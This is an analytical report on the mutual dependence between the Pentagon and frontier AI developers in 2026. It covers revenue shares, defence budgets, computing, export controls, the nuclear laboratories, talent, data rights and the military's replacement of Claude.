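The Pentagon provides much less than 1 per cent of a leading developer's income. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reported that Anthropic took in $17 billion between July and September 2026. That is about $185 million a day, so the $200 million ceiling on its July 2025 agreement with the Pentagon equals about 26 hours of sales. Yet the Pentagon had come to rely on Claude so heavily that the thought of losing it alarmed senior officials.

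A small payment can buy something the buyer badly needs, so revenue alone cannot show who depends on whom. Keohane and Nye's tests of sensitivity and vulnerability are a better guide than revenue when applied separately to each thing the two sides exchange.

### The Pentagon's money

Anthropic's agreement with the Pentagon had a planned term of two years, so it could bring in at most $100 million a year on average. At its third-quarter pace, the company's revenue is $68 billion a year, so the Pentagon's share is at most about 0.15 per cent. The share was larger when the two sides signed. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2025 was $1.4 billion, and at that pace the agreement was worth up to 1.8 per cent of annual revenue.

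The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* reports OpenAI's revenue for the same three months of 2026, equivalent to $40 billion a year. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, reported an annual rate of roughly $50 billion at the end of November. An identical contract is worth between 0.2 and 0.25 per cent of OpenAI's income at those rates. Both revenue figures come from unnamed sources, and OpenAI does not publish full accounts, but its revenue would have to be no more than a quarter of the reported level for the share to reach 1 per cent. For Google's parent company, Alphabet, which took in about $400 billion in 2025, the share is about 0.025 per cent. The contract ceiling understates what xAI has at stake, because its owner, SpaceX, also launches military satellites.

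The ceilings leave out sales through contractors such as Palantir. The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation* reports that Thiyagu Ramasamy, who runs the company's public-sector business, told the court in March that he expected to lose more than $150 million a year from current and expected Pentagon contracts. He had expected more than $500 million a year from all public-sector customers. Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, as Franzen reported in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (2026), and would pass $50 billion for the year even if growth stopped in the autumn. The expected public-sector revenue was about 1 per cent of that annual total.

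Anthropic's larger worry was losing other customers. Its chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, told the court that the government's actions could cost the company several billion dollars in 2026, because defence contractors might drop Claude and other businesses might be scared off. One financial technology firm had already cut a $10 million contract to $5 million, and more than 100 business customers had asked Anthropic about the consequences of associating with it. Axios' *Anthropic vs. White House puts $60 billion at risk* (2026) suggested that private investors' money was also in danger.

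Most of this has not visibly happened. Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose from about $4.7 billion at the start of the year to $17 billion. It also raised another $65 billion in May, according to *Sovereign by necessity*, a study of national AI programmes by Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) of the University of Surrey. The company might have grown faster without the dispute, and the California court's preliminary injunction limited the damage. It still warned in its October prospectus that customers might delay purchases or demand extra contractual protection, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026). On this evidence, Anthropic was much more sensitive to losing the Pentagon's goodwill than to losing its money, and has not so far proved very vulnerable to losing either.

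A developer that ran short of cash could become more dependent on the state. Forlini reported that OpenAI's revenue had stalled about 20 per cent below its internal target, that it was struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round, and that it expected to spend $45 billion more than it earned in 2026. With $130 billion in hand, it could continue at that rate for almost three years. In a paper for the London research institute Chatham House, *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment*, Bego (2026) argues that strategic rivalry could put pressure on governments to keep the AI market afloat. A bail-out would make a developer rely on state money in a way that no current contract does.

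### AI in the defence budget

The four agreements of July 2025 could together cost the Pentagon $400 million a year, or 0.04 per cent of the $1 trillion in defence funding for 2026 shown in the U.S. Government's budget. The Pentagon could pay ten times as much without much strain, so the price does not show how badly it needs the models.

The Department of War plans to spend far more on AI hardware. Its *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) puts the total request for 2027 at $1.45 trillion. The largest known item for AI computing is the AI Arsenal, a plan to build secure data centres and fill them with government-owned supercomputers (DefenseScoop, *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal*). Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request* reports a new budget line for "sovereign" AI infrastructure, and the trade site ExecutiveGov reports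 a new group for autonomous warfare.

| Item in the 2027 request | Amount | Share of the total request |
|---|---|---|
| Sovereign AI infrastructure | $4.2 billion | 0.3% |
| AI Arsenal | $29.5 billion | 2.0% |
| Defense Autonomous Warfare Group | nearly $55 billion | 3.8% |
| Next-generation technology and autonomy | $102.5 billion | 7.1% |

These items may overlap, so adding them up would be misleading. Much of the autonomy money would go to drones, and much of the total depends on Congress passing a separate spending bill. Still, the AI Arsenal alone would cost more than 70 times as much in one year as the four agreements with developers. The Pentagon seems to care more about owning computers than about saving money on models.

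### Frontier models

The Pentagon was highly sensitive to losing Claude in February 2026, but by September it had moved most of its classified work to other models, which suggests that its vulnerability to losing any one developer is now fairly small. It would be more vulnerable to losing all of them at once, because it would then have to train a model itself or make do with one that anybody can download.

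The Pentagon could afford to train a frontier model. Woodward and Rogoyski cite estimates that a frontier training programme costs hundreds of millions of dollars in 2026 and will cost one to three billion by late 2027. Even three billion is only 0.2 per cent of the Pentagon's requested budget. But the Pentagon lacks the accumulated know-how of the leading laboratories, and Woodward and Rogoyski point out that money alone does not buy it.

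Matching an older model is much easier. According to the same study, better algorithms halve the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. A state content to be 16 months behind would need a quarter of the computing originally needed, and one two years behind an eighth. An older model may be good enough for sorting documents but could be dangerous in cyber defence, where an attacker may have this year's model.

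In July 2026, British and American government evaluators tested AI models on a simulated company network, where a complete attack took 32 steps and would have taken a human expert about 20 hours. The leading American models reached step 28.5 on average, and the strongest completed the attack six or seven times in ten. Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose weights (trained parameters) are free to download, reached step 17 on average and completed the attack once in ten attempts. The evaluators had switched off the American models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would have got less out of them. A military that lost access to every American developer would have kept some capability on this task but lost a good deal of it, and the Pentagon would probably hesitate to rely on a Chinese model at all.

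For models, the armed forces depend more on the developers than the developers do on them, but mainly on the developers as a group rather than on any single one. This gives the developers power only if they act together, which they did not do in February.

### Clouds and chips

A model used for secret work must run in a data centre cleared to hold secrets. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle supply most of the Pentagon's commercial cloud computing under a shared 2022 contract worth up to $9 billion. Some of these companies also supply computing to AI developers. According to the investment firm InterCapital, Anthropic gets its computing through three large contracts with Amazon, Google and SpaceX. All three suppliers do business with the Pentagon, and Google and SpaceX also compete with Anthropic for military work.

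This gives the Pentagon a possible hold over Anthropic that doesn't depend on what it pays the company. If Hegseth had literally enforced his announced ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic against those three suppliers, the company could have lost the computers on which it trains and runs Claude. That would have hurt it more than any loss of contract revenue. The formal designation was narrower than the ban he announced. The suppliers would also have had strong reasons to resist the ban, since Anthropic has committed to spending about $895 billion in the future, most of it on computing and related infrastructure.

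Computing power is highly concentrated. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the United States and China control about 90 per cent of the computing power used to develop and run frontier models. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), Pilz and colleagues put the American share at about 75 per cent and the Chinese share at 15 per cent in a sample of 500 machines. They also found that companies' share of the total rose from 40 per cent in 2019 to 80 per cent in 2025, as private spending grew faster than spending by governments and universities. Bego notes that the large American cloud firms invested more than $300 billion in 2025 alone. SpaceX's Colossus 2 site has about 550,000 AI processors, more than five times as many as the European Union plans for each of its "gigafactories".

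The AI Arsenal would give the Pentagon roughly as much computing capacity as that one site. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a cluster of 100,000 processors, the usual unit for frontier work in 2026, costs three to five billion dollars. At that price, $29.5 billion would buy between 590,000 and 980,000 processors, though hardened buildings would take some of the money. If Congress funds the Arsenal, the Pentagon could run its most sensitive work without a commercial cloud. It might also have enough computing to train a frontier model, in which case hardware would no longer be the main obstacle.

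The Pentagon would still need to buy the chips. Nvidia designs most of the leading AI processors, and TSMC makes nearly all of them, mostly in Taiwan. A war there would hurt both the Pentagon and the developers, and no amount of spending would replace the factories quickly. Both therefore have a stake in what happens to Taiwan, but this shared vulnerability gives neither side power over the other.

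A military can depend less on its cloud supplier than it appears to. In August 2025 the *Guardian* reported that Unit 8200, Israel's military surveillance agency, was keeping recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands. Microsoft investigated, and in September it cut off the unit's access to some cloud storage and AI services. By then, according to the newspaper's sources, the unit had taken only days to move its data out, as much as 8,000 terabytes, and planned to transfer it to Amazon. Stored recordings are easier to move than software that an army has built around one supplier's tools, so this was probably one of the easier cases.

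### Land, export permission and protection

Developers need sites for data centres, and the state has land to offer. A cluster of 100,000 processors draws 130 to 180 megawatts, and neighbours increasingly object. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a survey in which opposition to local data centres rose by 12 percentage points in four months. In July 2025 the Energy Department chose four of its own sites for private data centres, including Oak Ridge and Savannah River, and the Air Force later offered to lease about 3,100 acres on five bases. Developers have mostly built on private land, so they could manage without these sites for now, but they will depend on them more if local opposition stops them building elsewhere.

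AI developers depend on the government for permission to sell abroad, which they cannot get from anyone else. The government's export order of June 2026 led Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models from all customers, and the more widely used one did not return internationally until 1 July, 19 days after the order. At Anthropic's average second-quarter revenue of about $127 million a day, a complete 19-day halt in sales would have cost about $2.4 billion. The real loss must have been smaller, because the company's other models stayed on sale, but even a tenth of that sum would exceed the ceiling on its Pentagon agreement. David Linthicum, a cloud analyst quoted in Fortune (2026), thought OpenAI might hesitate to release its next model for fear of a similar order. Developers are clearly more exposed than the state here, since the state loses little by withholding permission, apart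 from some goodwill among allies.

It is harder to tell who depends more on whom for protection against theft and cyberattacks, because nobody has published enough to show whether developers or the state would lose more if the other stopped sharing information. Intelligence agencies can know which foreign groups are trying to steal a model, and a company has no good way to find this out alone. Developers also see things that the state does not. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a group, which it linked to the Chinese state, using its coding agent to attack about 30 organisations, including government bodies. The agent did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. A developer that stopped sharing such discoveries would leave the government less able to defend itself.

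### The defence laboratories

Three laboratories do most of the scientific work on American nuclear weapons. Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore design the warheads, and Sandia engineers the non-nuclear parts. All three belong to the Energy Department's National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), not to the Pentagon. They have very large computers and knowledge that the law forbids companies to gather, and AI developers might want both.

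| Agreement | What the developer contributed | What the government side contributed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and the NNSA, from April 2024 | Claude, and engineers to build a filter | Weapons experts, a secure setting for tests and a list of warning signs |
| OpenAI and Los Alamos, July 2024 | GPT-4o | Biologists, and laboratory tasks on which to test it |
| OpenAI and all three laboratories, January 2025 | A reasoning model, and researchers with clearances | The Venado supercomputer at Los Alamos, and staff with secret problems to solve |
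| Anthropic and Livermore, July 2025 | Claude for up to 10,000 staff | A large group of scientific users |
| Genesis Mission, December 2025 | Models, chips, cloud services and technical staff from 24 organisations | Supercomputers, experimental facilities and federal scientific data |

The nuclear tests are the clearest case of a developer needing the state. A company has to know whether its model could help someone build a bomb, but most of the information it would need to judge the model's answers is classified. The NNSA's experts could question Claude and recognise a dangerous reply. They then gave Anthropic a list of warning signs that was safe to share, which the company used to build a filter that separates worrying conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that the filter was right about 96 per cent of the time in early tests on artificial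 conversations. No private firm could have taken the NNSA's place. If the agency withdrew, Anthropic would lose little revenue, but it would have to guess whether its model could help someone build a nuclear weapon.

President Trump's February order to stop using Anthropic's products also covered the Energy Department. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon therefore put at risk the Energy Department's work on keeping nuclear secrets out of a chatbot.

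The laboratories depend less on developers. They maintained the nuclear arsenal for decades without language models, though losing the models will affect them more as scientists build them into their work. The laboratories are also less vulnerable because OpenAI's model at Los Alamos runs on a government machine, which the laboratory moved to a classified network later in 2025. If OpenAI ended the arrangement, it could withhold the next model but would find it much harder to switch off the current one, although the agreement might still require the laboratory to stop using it.

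The nuclear weapons laboratories no longer have enough computing power for developers to depend on them. Los Alamos's Venado supercomputer has about 2,560 of Nvidia's combined CPU-GPU processors, roughly a fortieth of the number in a standard frontier cluster. El Capitan, which Livermore uses to simulate nuclear weapons, has about 44,000 AMD processors. The chips differ, so these counts are only a rough guide, but a leading developer can rent more AI computing power than either laboratory owns.

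President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025 to pool the Energy Department's supercomputers and scientific data and use them to build AI for research in areas from fusion to national security. The following month, 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Nvidia, signed memoranda of understanding with the department. Such memoranda state intentions and rarely oblige anyone to pay. Developers may value the mission most for its data and experimental facilities, which they could not easily copy. The government is partly using it to get computing and models that its own budget has not provided.

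### States without a frontier developer

France has tried to keep the relationship between its military and AI developers domestic. In January 2026 its armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement that gives all the French armed services access to models from Mistral, a Paris company, on infrastructure under French control. Mistral is far smaller than the leading American developers, so the ministry's orders probably matter more to it than the Pentagon's do to OpenAI. A decision in Washington cannot cut off the ministry's access to these models, but the ministry accepts that they are usually some way behind the best American ones, and they still run on processors designed in the United States.

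Most countries are more dependent on foreign partners. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an index of national AI programmes in which about 70 per cent of projects had a foreign partner, usually an American one. The United Arab Emirates secured an agreement for a five-gigawatt data-centre campus, but had to accept American export conditions and limits on its co-operation with China. A military in this position depends on both a foreign company and that company's government, and has little that either needs.

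Such states may respond as Europe, Russia and China did to American control of GPS. The United States kept the ability to deny GPS in a crisis, and each of the three paid for its own system, Europe despite decades of alliance with Washington. Those systems cost tens of billions of dollars in all, but their owners had to build them only once. A frontier model needs replacing every few months, so a state that wants independence in AI would have to keep paying for new models.

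### The missing figures

Much of this weighing rests on contract ceilings and on claims that the parties made during a lawsuit. Several unpublished numbers would make it firmer:

- what each developer actually receives from military customers, including through Palantir and the cloud companies
- how much classified AI computing the Pentagon owns, and how much it rents
- the share of each developer's revenue that comes from abroad, and so depends on export permission
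- whether a defence laboratory may keep running a model after its agreement with the developer ends
- how much slower or worse classified work became when the Pentagon removed Claude, for how long, and what the change cost

The last of these would do the most to settle how much the Pentagon depended on Anthropic. If the work recovered within weeks at a cost of a few million dollars, the Pentagon never depended very heavily on the company, even though its officials feared it did. If analysts worked at half speed for months during the war with Iran, a company that drew well under 1 per cent of its income from the Pentagon had considerable power over it. The Pentagon presumably has at least a rough idea which is true, but it has little reason to publish the answer while it is still bargaining with the other developers.

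## Who depends more on whom for talent and data

How fast the Pentagon recovers from losing an AI supplier depends partly on whether it has people who can install, test and adapt the next model, and it has few. But it also holds records of military operations that no developer can buy, which may help it bargain for expertise it is unable to hire.

### Why armed forces lack AI researchers

Pay is the most obvious obstacle to recruiting AI researchers into government. The ordinary federal pay scale stops just short of $200,000 a year, while senior researchers at the leading developers can earn millions, much of it in shares. Agencies can pay some specialists more, but not enough to close the gap. A researcher who joins the government may also lose access to the largest computers.

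Citizenship rules shrink the pool further, because normally only US citizens can hold a security clearance. MacroPolo, a think tank, estimated that in 2022 only 37 per cent of top-tier AI researchers at American institutions had earned their first degree in the United States, while 38 per cent had earned it in China. Some of the foreign graduates have since become citizens, but many could not work on a classified project. A developer can have these people do most of its research and send a few cleared employees to adapt the resulting models for the military. The Pentagon therefore benefits from the work of people it could not employ when it buys those models.

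The military is also short of staff and tools for putting models to use. In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), an anonymous US official described paying for Claude at home and doing in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. The official could not build agents on GenAI.mil or connect it to an email inbox. This is one person's estimate, but it suggests access to a good model does not help much without engineers to connect it to everyday work.

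### Company engineers beside military staff

The Pentagon makes up part of the shortage by borrowing people. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) draws on more than 400 pages covering the July 2025 agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, and some later amendments. The news site obtained the pages by suing under the Freedom of Information Act.

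All four companies agreed to brief officials on how their models perform and where the technology is heading, comment on the Pentagon's plans for adopting AI, and send engineers and policy experts to tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through an imagined crisis. In return, the Pentagon could give them test data for military tasks and briefings on its missions, threats and plans. Google also agreed to brief the Pentagon on how adversaries use AI.

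The companies would also forecast the risks of upcoming models, so that the Pentagon could "avoid strategic surprise". Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, told The Intercept that this was a conflict of interest, and that developers' forecasts tend to stress risks that serve their interests, such as an arms race with China. She would rely on independent assessors instead. Such assessors would be more impartial, but they would need the developers' cooperation to assess models still in development.

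An amendment of 27 February 2026 allows OpenAI to place engineers inside the military, including at combatant commands, the headquarters that run operations in a region such as the Middle East. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reports that OpenAI's work also includes testing and refining "Mission Models" for national security. The company and the Pentagon dispute whether one document describing these models was final. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* says the Pentagon planned a working group of developers, cloud providers and its own officials.

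The government blacked out much of the contract, and the released pages do not show how many engineers went to which commands. A contract also records only what the company promised to do. If many engineers went, that matters for hold-up, because an engineer who has spent a year inside a headquarters knows both the model and the headquarters' problems, while a rival's engineers would arrive knowing only their own model.

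Defence laboratories draw on AI developers' expertise in a similar way. Besides its work with Los Alamos, OpenAI was already working with the Air Force Research Laboratory when it set up its government division in June 2025, according to Breaking Defense's *‘OpenAI For Government’ launches with $200M win from Pentagon CDAO* (2025).

### Reserve commissions for executives

In 2025, the Army commissioned Palantir's Shyam Sankar and three other executives to serve in Detachment 201, a reserve unit for senior technologists. Three more joined in June 2026, from the internet company Cloudflare, the investment firm Sutter Hill Ventures and Facebook's original AI research group. According to the U.S. Army's *Army commissions second cohort of tech executives into Executive Innovation Corps* (2026), such recruits keep their civilian careers, and a faster process has cut the time needed to bring them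 in from more than 18 months to about six.

The first four tech executives commissioned into Detachment 201 helped the Army plan how to send software developers to operational units, find weak points in munitions supply and adapt self-driving technology to flying and seagoing robots. An Army spokesman told DefenseScoop that they must disclose their finances and stay out of any matter that affects them, and that a lawyer reviews each task (*Army commissions 3 more tech executives into Detachment 201*, 2026). These rules limit how the Army can use the executives. Its chief technology officer, Alex Miller, said that Sankar, one of the best-known people in military AI, could not deal with any AI programme as a reservist and had mostly helped with managing talent.

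The unit is also tiny. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that its members would each serve about 120 hours a year, so all seven together would provide 840 hours, less than half of one full-time employee's year. They may give generals good advice, but they do not replace a research staff.

### Former officials who join developers

People also move from government to developers, bringing knowledge of secret programmes and purchasing rules. OpenAI put Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had run the National Security Agency, on its board in June 2024. Anthropic formed an advisory council in August 2025 that included Patrick Shanahan, a former acting defence secretary, and Jill Hruby, who had led the National Nuclear Security Administration. Hiring a recent official can save time, because someone who left within the past two years can often regain a security clearance without a full new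 investigation.

A developer could replace most of these people, since Washington has many former officials. Their influence is also limited. Federal law permanently bars them from representing a company to the government on specific matters they handled in office, and Anthropic's council did not stop the Pentagon from threatening the company six months later.

### Whether researchers will do military work

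Two surveys from before the military began buying large language models suggest that researchers object to particular uses more than to military work in general. In autumn 2019, for one of them, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues surveyed 524 researchers who had published at leading machine-learning conferences (*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, 2021). About 58 per cent strongly opposed other researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, but only 6 per cent strongly opposed work on military logistics.

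Aiken, Kagan and Page, of Georgetown University, surveyed 160 AI professionals in American industry for their 2020 study, *"Cool Projects" or "Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?"* Most were positive or neutral about working on Pentagon-funded AI, and they were more willing if a project had a humanitarian purpose. The sample was small, and Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine and the 2026 dispute may have changed opinions since then, in either direction. Still, the findings fit the open letter of February 2026, in which Google and OpenAI employees objected to two uses rather than to defence contracts as such.

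Employees have some power over these contracts because the contracts are small. Suppose a contract earns a developer a profit of 50, and each senior researcher who resigns over it costs the company 10. The sixth resignation turns the contract into a loss. But if the government would punish a refusal in ways that cost the company 200, the company does better to keep the contract until 25 people have left. By this reasoning, the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic weakened the bargaining power of employees at every other developer, because it made refusal look more expensive.

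Employees may have helped change OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon. Palazzolo reported for The Information that current and former staff criticised the deal on social media on the Monday after the company signed it, and that many customers had already deleted the ChatGPT app. OpenAI announced a change that night. Axios' *OpenAI, Pentagon add more surveillance protections to AI deal* (2026) includes part of the new wording, in which the Pentagon accepted a more explicit limit on domestic surveillance. The sale still went ahead, and the effect of the staff's criticism cannot be separated from that of the customers' reaction.

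Employees have less influence over what the military can buy from other companies. After Google left Project Maven in 2018, the head of the Pentagon's Silicon Valley office said that 60 companies had applied for its latest AI project. Google itself soon won other defence work, including a contract to find corrosion on navy ships using drone images, according to *When Deft Hands Are Needed*, Trope's legal study of how the Pentagon acquires rights in AI.

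### What each side knows

Developers trained their models largely on the open internet, which contains few recordings from warships' sensors and almost no current intelligence reports. The results of real operations may be the most valuable records. A company can pay people to write fictional intelligence reports, but only the military and intelligence agencies can find out which real reports were right.

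The military does not keep all the data that could train AI models, and it cannot bargain with data it discards. US warships produce about 150 terabytes of raw sensor data a day. *Ukraine’s AI Gambit Shows Middle Powers How to Play a Weak Hand* (Steckler and Winter-Levy, 2026) quotes a Navy technology chief who said that the service captures "minuscule percentages" of it.

Developers have the model weights, the training methods and records of commercial use, which show where a model fails. They may be unable to see such records from classified networks, as was the case for Anthropic with Claude Gov. The military test data promised in the 2025 agreements would help to fill that gap.

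Until 2026, models on classified networks could take secret documents as temporary input but could not be trained on them. Training changes a model's weights, so the model carries patterns from the documents into later work. The Decoder, a technology news site, described a plan to let companies train military versions of their models on secret data. The Pentagon would own the data, company staff would need clearances to see it, and tests on unclassified data would come first. Training would take place on copies of the models in a secure data centre, according to Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models on classified military*.

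Intelligence law complicates training AI models on intelligence data. *The Collection Fallacy* (Feldman, 2026) explains that the rules assume agencies hold separate records, which they can find and delete. Guidance from November 2024 applies those rules when an agency adapts a model using covered intelligence data. But training turns records into statistical weights, and an agency can't simply find one person's record in the weights and delete it.

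### Who owns an adapted model

Let W stand for the developer's original weights and ΔW for the changes that training on secret data makes. The adapted model is then

W + ΔW

The developer normally owns a model's original weights. The Pentagon has good reason to keep the weight changes from training on classified data inside a secure building, since someone might be able to extract secrets from them. Neither side can do much with these changes alone, because they are specific to the original weights. They will not work in another company's model, and usually not in the same company's next one.

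*DOD Releases Intellectual Property Guidebook*, by the law firm PilieroMazza, explains that the Pentagon normally licenses the technology it pays for rather than owning it, and that its rights depend partly on who funded development. Under the standard rules, it gets the widest rights in work it funded entirely and much narrower rights in work the company funded. Developers paid for their frontier models, so the standard rules would give the Pentagon little control over W. However, the July 2025 agreements are "other transactions", so they may set different rights.

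In August 2025 the Pentagon issued an AI supplement to its *Intellectual Property Guidebook for DoD Acquisition* (2025). The supplement advises officials who plan to retrain a model to decide early how they will secure rights to the training data, weights and documentation. The Pentagon learned the value of such planning from its aircraft programs. In 2006 congressional auditors found that missing rights to technical data had limited its options for maintaining the C-17 and the F-22.

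| Part of an adapted model | Who usually has it | What the Pentagon needs to carry on alone |
|---|---|---|
| Original weights | The developer | A copy, and permission to run and change it |
| Secret training data | The Pentagon | Records in a form that another model can use |
| Changes to the weights | Depends on the contract | Rights in the original weights as well |
| Training methods | The developer | Staff who can repeat the work |
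| Military tests and results | Depends on who ran them | Its own copies |

Trope found nine references to retraining in the supplement's 15 pages, but nothing about who will do it. He considers this the most important question to settle in advance. If the Pentagon can retrain a model itself, it could make a reconnaissance model pick targets, a use the developer may have meant to forbid. Some developers might refuse to bid on those terms.

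Adapting a model ties the Pentagon to its supplier less than it would if new versions appeared less often. Hegseth's January 2026 memorandum calls for the latest models within 30 days of their public release. Suppose adapting each new version costs 20 units, and moving to another company's model costs the same 20 plus 5 for changing formats. The Pentagon has to spend the 20 either way, so switching adds only 5. The extra cost stays this low only if the Pentagon keeps the data, the tests and people who know how to use them. If the developer's engineers did all the adapting, much of the necessary know-how would leave with them.

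### How Palantir came to own Maven

Palantir has a firmer position than any model developer because the military stores and organizes its data on Palantir's platform. Toh and Mullins point out that taxpayers funded the development of the Maven Smart System after Palantir took over from Google, yet Palantir owns it.

The Pentagon extended the arrangement one purchase at a time. ExecutiveBiz's *Palantir USG Lands $795M Army Contract for Maven Smart System Software License* reports that in May 2025 the Army added $795 million for software licences running to 2029. In September the Marine Corps bought a licence covering all Marines, according to U.S. Marine Corps' *Marine Corps partners with Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office* (2025). The following January the Army placed an order worth up to $3.2 million without competition because, according to the procurement database HigherGov,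 the government believed only one company could supply the product. By March every regional command was using Maven, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). Each purchase may have been sensible at the time, but each gave the military more to move if it ever left Maven.

Palantir owns the software, but that does not by itself mean it owns the records stored there. The military could presumably copy those records, but it would have more trouble rebuilding the definitions used to identify targets and threats in raw data, and the links between records. Kamien argued that contractors own these definitions and links.

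The removal of Claude suggests that the platform is harder to replace than a model. In September 2026 Emil Michael told reporters that all Maven work had moved to other companies' models months earlier. Palantir stayed throughout. Michael also said that Maven's users preferred the newer ChatGPT models to Anthropic's and found xAI's Grok faster, though he had good reason to present the change as a success. Nobody has tried keeping the models and replacing Palantir.

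### Ukraine's terms for battlefield data

Ukraine has used data to bargain more deliberately than the Pentagon has. *Ukraine to share wartime combat data with allies to help train AI* (Hunder, 2026) reports that its defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, has called its wartime records one of the country's "cards" in negotiations. In March 2026 he opened them to allied countries and to companies. The collection contains millions of labelled images from tens of thousands of combat flights, and Ukraine already uses it to train the target-recognition software in Delta, its battle-management network, according to Euromaidan Press' *9,000 drones, terabytes a day*.

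Partners may train models on the data but may not take the videos away. A centre in the defence ministry controls access and can change or withdraw permission. Steckler and Winter-Levy argue that these terms give partners a reason to stay, because the war keeps producing new data. If old footage loses half its value every six months, a developer that leaves will be relying on data worth a quarter as much after a year. Ukraine also lets foreign companies try their products near the front through its "Test in Ukraine" programme, which CEPA's *Ukraine’s World-Beating Combat Library Opens for Business* describes.

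Ukraine needs its allies too much to threaten to cut off their access to its data entirely, and synthetic data may become good enough to replace some of its footage. The footage is also more useful for drone software than for language models, so drone companies have more reason to want it than frontier model developers do. Under the Pentagon's plan for training on secret data, as in Ukraine, developers would work where the military keeps the data. A military that sets these terms can switch developers without giving up its data.

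### Which tie is harder to replace

On present evidence, the armed forces depend on developers for talent more than developers depend on the armed forces for data. The Pentagon would probably find expertise harder to replace than data. It already owns most of its records and can show them to a new supplier, but it would need years to recruit and train a research staff, and rules on pay and citizenship might still prevent it from doing so. Developers can hire former officials fairly easily but cannot produce secret data, though so far their commercial products have sold very well without it.

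The Pentagon could test this judgement by having its own staff adapt a new model to a classified task without company engineers and comparing the result with a joint team's. If its staff did nearly as well, the Pentagon would depend less on outside talent than it appears to. It could also train one copy of a model on secret records and let another copy look them up when needed. If the trained copy did much better, the Pentagon's data would be more valuable to any developer that wants military customers. A trial transfer of one command's Maven data to a rival platform would show how much Palantir's position depends on how hard it is to switch.

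## Can a developer be replaced, and do its limits on use survive?

The Pentagon has twice had to manage without an AI developer it was relying on. Google left Project Maven in 2018, and in 2026 the Pentagon ordered its own staff to remove Claude within about six months. These are rough natural experiments, since much else changed at the same time, but they are better evidence than what each side claimed in advance. The questions in each case are whether the military's work carried on and whether the limits the developer wanted still restricted anybody afterwards.

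### Google's departure from Project Maven

Google's part of Maven was software that picked out vehicles, people and other objects in drone footage. In April 2018 several thousand employees signed a letter asking the company to leave the project. On 1 June Google told staff that it would not renew the contract, which ran until March 2019, so the Pentagon had about nine months' notice. A week later Google published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons.

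Palantir took over the contract, and Toh and Mullins note that Microsoft, Amazon and the computer-vision company Clarifai also worked on Maven after Google left. Google kept its ban for almost seven years, until 2025, but the ban never restricted the Pentagon, which went on to use Maven far more widely than it had in 2018.

Google was easy for the Pentagon to replace on Maven. The project was about a year old, several companies could build image-recognition software, and few commanders had probably come to rely on Google's version.

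### What the military had built on Claude

Claude was more deeply embedded. It reached classified users through Amazon's Top Secret cloud and Palantir's AI Platform, according to Semafor's *Palantir partnership is at heart of Anthropic, Pentagon rift*. In February 2026 a senior official told Axios that the military would struggle to replace it quickly because the other companies were "just behind" in specialised government uses (*Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*). The admission is more believable because the official was threatening to drop Anthropic at the time and so had reason to play down the difficulty.

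Staff used Claude to search large datasets and write software, and some had built agents on it to sift data. Fortune (2026) reported that the Pentagon had confirmed Claude was key to its preparations for the strike on Iran. Maven also used Claude. Two people familiar with the system said its prompts and workflows (series of automated tasks) had been built with Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code. One said Palantir would have to replace Claude with another model and rebuild parts of the software, according to The Star's *Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software* (2026).

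Replacing Claude therefore involved several tasks. Connecting Maven to a different model may be fairly quick. Rewriting prompts takes longer, because wording that works well with one model may work badly with another. Staff also have to rebuild their agents, and security officials have to certify the changed system for secret networks. Estimates of how long the removal would take varied partly because people were counting different tasks.

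### The removal, from March to October

Early reports suggested that Claude would be hard to replace. Air Force Times (2026) carried interviews from March with Pentagon staff, former officials and contractors, most of them anonymous. One official said some searches Claude used to do were now being done by hand in Microsoft Excel. A contractor called Claude the best model and complained that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same query. Joe Saunders, who runs the government contractor RunSafe Security, said certifying a replacement for an existing system could take 12 to 18 months. The Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month even to start moving the operations in Iran off Claude, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

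These accounts reflect reluctance as well as difficulty. Some staff were "slow-rolling" the change because they were still building workflows on Claude. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to delay, hoping the government and Anthropic would settle before the deadline.

The Star's *Pentagon tests rival AI models in race to replace Anthropic* (2026) describes a trial of alternatives that began three days after Hegseth's designation. In five regional commands, 25 "power users", people who already relied heavily on AI, tried models from OpenAI, Google and others on a platform separate from Maven. The models responded differently to the same prompts, and users got better results by tailoring prompts to each one. A senior official said that users had resisted less than the Pentagon expected, but declined to give scores or rankings.

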